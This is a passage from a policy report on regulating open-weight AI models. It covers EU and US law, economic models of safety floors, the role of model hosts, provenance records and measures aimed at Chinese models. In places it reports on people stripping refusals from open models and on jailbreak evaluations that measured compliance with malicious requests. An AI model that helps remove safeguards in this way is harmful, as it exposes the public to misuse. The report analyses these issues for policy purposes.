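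Filtering is also better suited to biology than to cyber security. Thinking Machines says that much biological knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, such as which reagents and conditions work, and that models learn these from particular documents instead of deducing them. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as debugging it, so filtering out everything useful to a hacker would also make the model a much worse programmer. A model can also test an attack on a computer, see immediately whether it works and try again, whereas a biology experiment needs a laboratory and can take weeks. Filtering therefore offers little protection against cyber attacks, the area where Casper finds the evidence of danger most convincing.

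Filtering also loses much of its value once a comparable unfiltered model is public, because an attacker can download that one instead. It would work best if every developer of capable models had to do it, but no current law in Europe, the United States or China requires it.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act exempts open-source models from both duties if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, doesn't charge for the model, and licenses it so that anyone can use, change and share it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

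This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that line. Developers of these models, open or closed, have to notify the Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act emphasises documentation, warnings to downstream users and safeguards before release because open models are hard to monitor afterwards.

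Someone who modifies a model can legally become the provider of the new version. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. Removing safeguards takes far less, so people who strip refusals from open models don't take on a provider's duties. Even the 300 million tokens of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* would require only about 1/1,800 of the computation used to train that paper's models.

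Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They have to publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue also have to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It also focuses on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but gives them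 only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires a developer to get permission before publishing weights.

These thresholds leave out many of the people in an open ecosystem. Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train an open model. If it offers the model in Europe, the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but the California and New York laws don't cover it. If a hobbyist then removes the model's refusals and a redistributor compresses the result, the duties described here apply to neither of them.

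Efficient training can also keep a capable model below every threshold. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per active weight per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. If developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, fixed thresholds will miss increasingly capable models.

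China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected abilities. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, so they require little of a developer that only uploads weights for people abroad to download.

In the United States, federal testing is voluntary, and The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that it won't cover Chinese open-weight models. White House officials told American AI companies this in a closed meeting on 4 August 2026, according to its unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued that a regulatory regime would quickly become obsolete and strangle innovation. But exempting open-weight models leaves out the ones whose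 developers can't correct a mistake after release.

### How a weak rule can make models less safe

Regulators also have to decide which parties in the supply chain to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines this choice with a mathematical model of two parties. A general developer builds a base model with safety level β₀, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use and raises its safety to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two parties share the revenue.

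In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue evenly, their profits are

general developer: β₁/2 − β₀²

specialist: β₁/2 − (β₁ − β₀)²

Without regulation, each party adds 0.25, the point at which a little more safety would cost it as much as it earned. Final safety is therefore 0.5. A regulator can then set a safety floor, a minimum level that one or both parties have to reach. The formulas give these results for different floors:

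| Floor | Safety from general developer | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the general developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

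Requiring the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.49 lowers final safety because the general developer stops contributing. It knows the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway, so it gives up 0.005 in revenue to save 0.0625 in costs. With a minimum of 0.40, final safety falls by a fifth.

In general, a floor backfires when it is lower than the safety level the parties would reach without it and the general developer earns more by leaving the specialist to do the minimum. In this example, that happens with any floor between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the general developer would lose more revenue than it saved, so it carries on as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor will backfire whenever both parties get a share of the revenue and their costs rise with the square of the safety they add. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the general developer's share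 is larger.

A floor of 0.60 for the specialist raises safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. Floors for both parties work better, and both earn more than they would without regulation. Each would gain if the other invested more, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so, and regulation makes those promises binding.

The result applies only partly to open weights. Airbnb and DoorDash pay nothing to the developers of the open models they use. Under the result's assumptions, a developer with no share of the revenue adds no safety, so a weak floor for the specialist cannot reduce the developer's effort. The result is more relevant to developers that publish weights and also earn money from businesses that build on them.

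The model also assumes that customers pay for safety and that the specialist can't reduce it. Neither assumption holds for fine-tuners who remove refusals, and a safety floor would be hard to enforce against people known only by a username.

### Rules that reward openness

The EU's exemption gives developers a reason to make their models more open. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how such a rule changes what developers release. In the paper, a developer chooses how open to make its model, from 0 to 1. If the model's openness is below a threshold, θ, the developer faces a penalty, p, such as the cost of the paperwork that open models are exempt from.

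Opening a model costs the developer licence revenue and the work of documenting it, but the developer saves on hosting and gains some reputation. It opens the model as far as the threshold only if the penalty is large enough:

p > θ × [(δ − ε − c) × α₁ + α₀]

α₀ is the base model's performance, and α₁ is its performance after a specialist has improved it. δ is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, ε is the developer's gain in reputation from an open one, and c is the cost of hosting.

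Suppose that both performance figures are 1, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and c is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.2, the penalty has to exceed 0.27 to get a developer to open its model. If the penalty is 0.2, the developer keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, so the rule costs it money without making the model more open. If the penalty is 0.3, it opens the model. If the regulator instead sets the threshold at 0.4 and the penalty at 0.5, the developer loses money whether it complies or pays, so it withdraws the model.

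The required penalty rises with the model's performance. Qiu and colleagues find that for weak models, a well-chosen rule can benefit both the developer and the specialist, because the specialist improves the model and there is more revenue to share. For strong models, such a rule mostly transfers money from the developer to the specialist.

Qiu and colleagues leave out safety risks and assume that more openness is generally good. If the strongest models are also the most dangerous to publish, a small reward for openness that leads developers to publish only weaker models may be better than a large one. Avoiding some paperwork is probably a small reward for a company with a successful closed model.

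### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a larger reward, an antitrust safe harbour that the leading American AI companies want. It would protect them from liability when they cooperate on security threats such as theft and distillation of their models. In return, a company that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

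The protection could be very useful to these companies. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a main reason for not cooperating more. Federal agencies added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that existing safe harbours offer only partial protection. It warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as competitors conspiring to limit output.

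The Manhattan Institute argues that regular American releases would give businesses an alternative to Chinese models with weaker safeguards. It cites a 2025 CAISI evaluation in which testers used common jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted attempts to hijack AI agents at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the study, so open weights don't have to mean poor security. The benefit of stronger safeguards would reach only people who use a model as released.

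The scheduled models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so good that rivals could use them to copy the company's best work. The Manhattan Institute concedes that this leaves a narrow range. As in the analysis by Qiu and colleagues, a company would accept the trade only if the protection were worth more than the revenue it gave up. A fixed schedule would also put pressure on the evaluators, because a failed test would make the company miss its deadline.

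Linking the two policies has another drawback. A company that refused the trade because it thought open releases were too dangerous would get no legal protection for cooperating with rivals on security.

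## Measures after the weights are public

Rules that apply before release don't affect models that people have already downloaded. Once the weights are public, those who can still limit misuse are the businesses that store, run or buy models or connect them to other systems, and the organisations that attackers target.

| Who | What they can see | What they can refuse | How people get round it | Legitimate use it burdens |
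|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Uploaders' accounts, files, descriptions and download counts | To store a model or keep an account open | Upload the model elsewhere or pass copies around privately | Security research that needs altered models |
| Registry of ready-to-run models | Which models people install | To list a model or offer it by default | Get the file from a host | Little, if the model stays available elsewhere |
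| Cloud provider | Who pays, how much computing they use and sometimes their traffic | To rent out machines | Buy hardware, change provider or use an intermediary | Work with confidential data |
| Agent platform | Add-ons and the actions agents take through the platform | Add-ons and permissions | Run an open-source agent on their own computer | New developers and unusual but harmless tasks |
| Large buyer | Suppliers' documents and the model's behaviour in its own systems | To buy or deploy a model | Rename the model and hide its origin | Small suppliers that can't afford the paperwork |
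| Target of an attack | Activity on its own systems | Connections, logins and payments | Disguise the attack or pick a weaker target | Customers who face extra checks |

### What hosts do now

Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary of the policy's May 2026 version. The company can also act case by case against new risks that no specific rule covers, but ConductAtlas notes that the policy doesn't define the criteria for doing so. The policy also requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that others will use their content to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

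Hugging Face leaves most altered models up. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 in July with tags such as "abliterated". By November, the company had removed one model that its uploader marketed for cyberattacks, but many others remained. Hugging Face evidently doesn't consider a lack of refusals enough reason to remove a model. According to Yeni Safak's *Most AI models fail terrorism safety tests*, Tech Against Terrorism wants restrictions on distributing altered models, but Hugging Face replied that some of the group's recommendations could undermine open research.

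A rule against advertising a model for crime is easy to enforce, but an uploader can satisfy it by rewriting the description. A rule about how models behave would require testing them. If an automated refusal test took ten minutes per model, 1,000 machines could test 3 million models in about three weeks. Deciding what to do with the results is harder, because altered models also have legitimate uses. One compromise would be to keep such models available only to people who identify themselves.

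Hugging Face has less excuse for leaving image tools unfiltered on its own site. It hosts them as Spaces, small applications that people use in a browser, where a filter is much harder to remove than in a downloaded model. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* found that 73 percent of the requests it monitored were sexual, and that 83 percent of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Hugging Face prohibits intimate images made without consent, yet only 3 percent of the Spaces in the audit showed any sign of checking their outputs.

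When one host does enforce a rule, users move some of the models to another. In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. Users had already begun organising to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they uploaded them to Hugging Face. That July, the AI news site Transformer sent Hugging Face links to such models, and the company removed only some of them, according to the site's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Still, 5,000 is about a seventh of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues had found on Civitai. The two counts don't cover exactly the same models, but they suggest that a ban by one host makes such models harder to find even when users organise against it.

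Relying on a host's discretion also has drawbacks, because a host with vague rules can remove satire as easily as malware. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* describes Hugging Face taking down models that imitated Xi Jinping's voice while leaving up similar models of Joe Biden.

### Reliance on one host

Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. According to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia’s $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*, Nvidia said more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used the site. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 and says Hugging Face will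 keep supporting other companies' chips and cloud services.

A single dominant host makes rules easier to enforce, since one decision affects most people who look for models. But a bad decision by the host, or government pressure on it, also affects almost everyone. Competing hosts with copies of the same models would reduce this dependence but make harmful models harder to remove.

Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when people run more models, including altered ones. But it has more to lose from lawsuits and regulation than Hugging Face did as an independent company. The Justice Department's review is about competition, so it may not affect how Hugging Face treats altered models.

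### Other points of control

Registries are probably the easiest place to intervene. If the registry that 10a Labs studied stopped offering altered models by default, developers would no longer remove safeguards by accident, and security researchers could still choose an altered model deliberately.

Cloud providers know who pays them, but often little else about their customers. Even a company that runs its own model can struggle to identify its users. Under the June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the company couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A cloud provider that tried to identify everyone running a dangerous model could also end up blocking it for all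 its customers, which wouldn't affect people who run it on their own hardware.

Large buyers can reward careful suppliers, though they can't stop anyone from publishing a model. Uren reports that DoorDash checks file hashes, accepts only secure file formats and uses several overlapping guardrails. Restricting formats helps because some older ones can run hidden code when opened. The guardrails still have to catch any bad behaviour the model learned in training.

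### Provenance records and agent identification

A provenance record lists where a model came from and what each person did to it. The record can identify each file by its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered even slightly. A redistributor who compressed a model would publish the hashes of the old and new files, describe the change, and sign the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone could then check the signature with the matching public key and follow the records back to the original model. The pharmacy in the earlier example could have used these records to find the base developer's warning about doses, which the redistributor had left out.

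A valid signature shows that the holder of a key made a statement, but the statement may be false. Developers who do not know each other therefore need someone they trust to confirm who holds each key, and a way to check at least some of the claims. They also need a reason to keep records. Hosts could display models with complete records first, and large buyers could refuse models without them. But someone who wants to hide a model's origin can still start a new record and claim to have trained the model from scratch.

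A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's weights or behaviour that may help identify the original even after someone renames it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists fingerprints among the measures that are harder to undo than ordinary safeguards. But a fingerprint identifies only the base model, so it can't show who changed the model afterwards.

Agent identification would let a website or another agent learn who is responsible for an agent. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that application providers give agents identifiers and log their activity. A website that doesn't know an agent must trust whoever issued its identifier, and the issuer must be able to cancel the identifier after misuse. Getting a new identifier must also cost something. Suppose an agent can gain $50 from a fraud and has a 20 percent chance of being caught and losing its deposit.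 The deposit must exceed $250 to make the fraud unprofitable on average. Honest newcomers would get their deposits back, but some couldn't afford to put down that much.

An identifier also gives little information about which model the agent runs, and an attacker can steal an honest agent's identifier. Without a good identification system, businesses may refuse all agents. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the news site The Record reported in November 2026 that United Airlines would block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats. That stops some attacks but also blocks customers who only want help booking a flight.

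### Safety and competition in the American debate

One test of whether a measure is about safety is whether it would also apply to an American model with the same weakness. By that test, most of the measures discussed in Washington in late 2026 are mainly about Chinese competition, though some would also improve safety.

Export controls on chips slow Chinese developers down whether or not they are careful. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that for several years, Chinese companies couldn't buy the most advanced American chips but appeared to be allowed to rent them in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department published a rule restricting this on 19 November 2026. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, or group of linked ones, that gives Chinese-headquartered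 companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The legal basis for the rule is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to advise that providing computing power was not itself subject to export rules, and that it had asked Congress to change this by law. Even if the rule survives, it will mostly affect training new models, since running an existing one takes far fewer chips.

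Restricting the weights themselves would be harder. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* quotes analysts who warn that banning freely available Chinese models could violate the First Amendment, which protects speech, and hurt start-ups that depend on them. They suggest publishing research on the models' security risks and discouraging government suppliers from using them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

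The Trump administration has considered a milder measure, requiring companies such as Airbnb to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the aim is to discourage this use without new restrictions, and it is unclear whether the plan will go ahead. Customers would learn where a model came from, but not whether anyone had tested it or removed its safeguards. Requiring companies to name every model they use, whatever its country of origin, and to publish test results would do more for safety. To comply, companies would also have to know which models they are running. In September, Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

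The House committees' joint report, announced on 20 November in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), makes 12 recommendations. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress's intelligence committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but American carriers kept buying its equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Replacing a model requires no work on cell towers, but tracking down every renamed copy could be harder than finding a piece of equipment.

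According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the committees recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. An existing order bans DeepSeek from federal civilian systems. The committees also recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and a standard for establishing where models come from. These measures would help an injured customer or a security team wherever the model was made, as long as the list also covered American models and later modifications.

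The committees' third main idea is a national initiative to build American open-weight models. It would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Uren considers the committees vague about the specific dangers of Chinese models but supports a domestic alternative. Such models could come with better tests and a supplier that American courts have jurisdiction over. However, people could remove their refusals as easily as the Financial Times removed those of Meta's Llama.

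Pressure on buyers may work without a ban. Mint reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk.

Several bills also focus on competition with China:

- The No Adversarial AI Act of June 2025 would bar federal agencies from using AI made by companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party or other foreign adversaries, unless they get special approval, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*.
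- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act could lead to sanctions on companies that copy American models through improper distillation. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported on a draft in April 2026.
- A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

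The FRONTIER Act is closer to a safety measure. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that its Democratic sponsor was rewriting it to expand safety-incident reporting and to override only state AI laws that are less strict. At the same time, lawmakers from both parties were trying to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

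China may restrict its open models before the United States does. In October, its commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to the country's list of export-controlled technologies, many of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must already register exports of these technologies while the ministry considers the final rules. It is still unclear what counts as exporting a model. Under strict rules, American businesses might get fewer new Chinese models but would keep using those they had already downloaded.

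### Adapting to models that already exist

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which abilities exist or who has them. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they expect restrictions to become less practical as training gets cheaper. For example, the computing for GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

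The path from a published model to its consequences can be divided into harmful use, initial harm and wider impact. Criminals using an altered model to find flaws in hospital software would be an example of harmful use. Society can avoid the harmful use, defend against the initial harm, or remedy the damage before it has a wider impact.

Avoidance makes attacks harder or riskier to attempt. Bernardi and colleagues suggest international agreements to track and prosecute attackers, along with better detection of intruders. These measures have less effect on an attacker whose government protects them.

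Hospitals and software companies can make attacks fail by using AI to find flaws before attackers do, sharing warnings and installing fixes. But a small hospital may run old equipment that it can't easily update. Defenders have their best opportunity while closed models are still ahead of open ones. The House Homeland Security Committee wants civilian federal agencies to be able to use advanced American models for this work. US research agencies invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws became common.

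Remedies limit the damage after an attack succeeds. Hospitals, for example, can keep backup power and paper records, and practise restoring their systems. Compensation can spread the financial cost, but it can't undo a death caused by delayed treatment.

The effects of these measures multiply. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success causes $5 million in losses, for a total of $100 million. If avoidance cuts attempts by 20 percent, defence halves the success rate, and remedies reduce the losses from each success by 30 percent, the total falls to $28 million. If cheap AI then tripled the number of attempts, the total would be $84 million, still below the original $100 million. No single measure has to be very effective, but each needs money and staff.

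Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that society can adapt slowly even to dangers it understands. It took decades to act on the harms of smoking. Adaptation also suits some harms better than others. For sexual deepfakes, for example, the main measures are criminal law beforehand and removing the image afterwards.

### Insurance and incident reports

Insurance can spread the cost of attacks. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $10 million, an insurer needs about $100,000 a year from each to cover the average loss. If the risks are independent, the number of claims will usually be close to ten a year. But if all the hospitals use the same model and one flaw affects them all at once, there may be no claims for decades and then $10 billion in claims in a single year. The average loss is the same, but few insurers could pay that much at once. Insurers could encourage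 safety by charging less to hospitals that test their models, provided the insurers can tell good tests from bad ones.

Data on past incidents would also be needed. A law can require a closed developer to report incidents, but an open developer may never learn what happened on someone else's computer. Reports about open models therefore have to come from victims, investigators and the companies that deploy the models. Each report should name the exact version of the model, its base model and who hosted it, or nobody will be able to tell which part of the supply chain failed.

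Existing databases show how difficult this is. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, reports AI Forensics' finding that seven of nine image-editing tools produced fake nudes without testers having to bypass any safeguard. The test used an AI-generated picture, yet the monitor's automated explanation classifies it as direct harm. Counting tests together with attacks on real people would make trends hard to interpret. As with steamboat explosions, the reports also need to be read with usage figures.

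### Which mechanisms each measure affects

The table shows what each measure would do if it worked as intended. "Partly" means the measure would weaken the mechanism only for some models or users, and "limits harm" means it would leave the mechanism in place but reduce the damage.

| Measure | Releases nobody can recall | Spread of altered copies | Competition to weaken safeguards | Lost information and responsibility | Failures among many agents | Selection of harmful variants |
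|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by hosts | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Safer registry defaults | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Provenance records | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Agent identification | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Safety tests required by large buyers | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
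| Chip export controls | Partly, by slowing new releases | No | No | No | No | No |
| Disclosure of Chinese models only | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| American open-weight models | No | No | Partly, if testing is strict | Partly | No | No |
| Incident reporting | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Insurance | Limits harm | Limits harm | Partly, if premiums reflect testing | Partly, by paying victims | Limits harm | No |
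| Societal adaptation | Limits harm | Limits harm | No | No | Limits harm | Limits harm |
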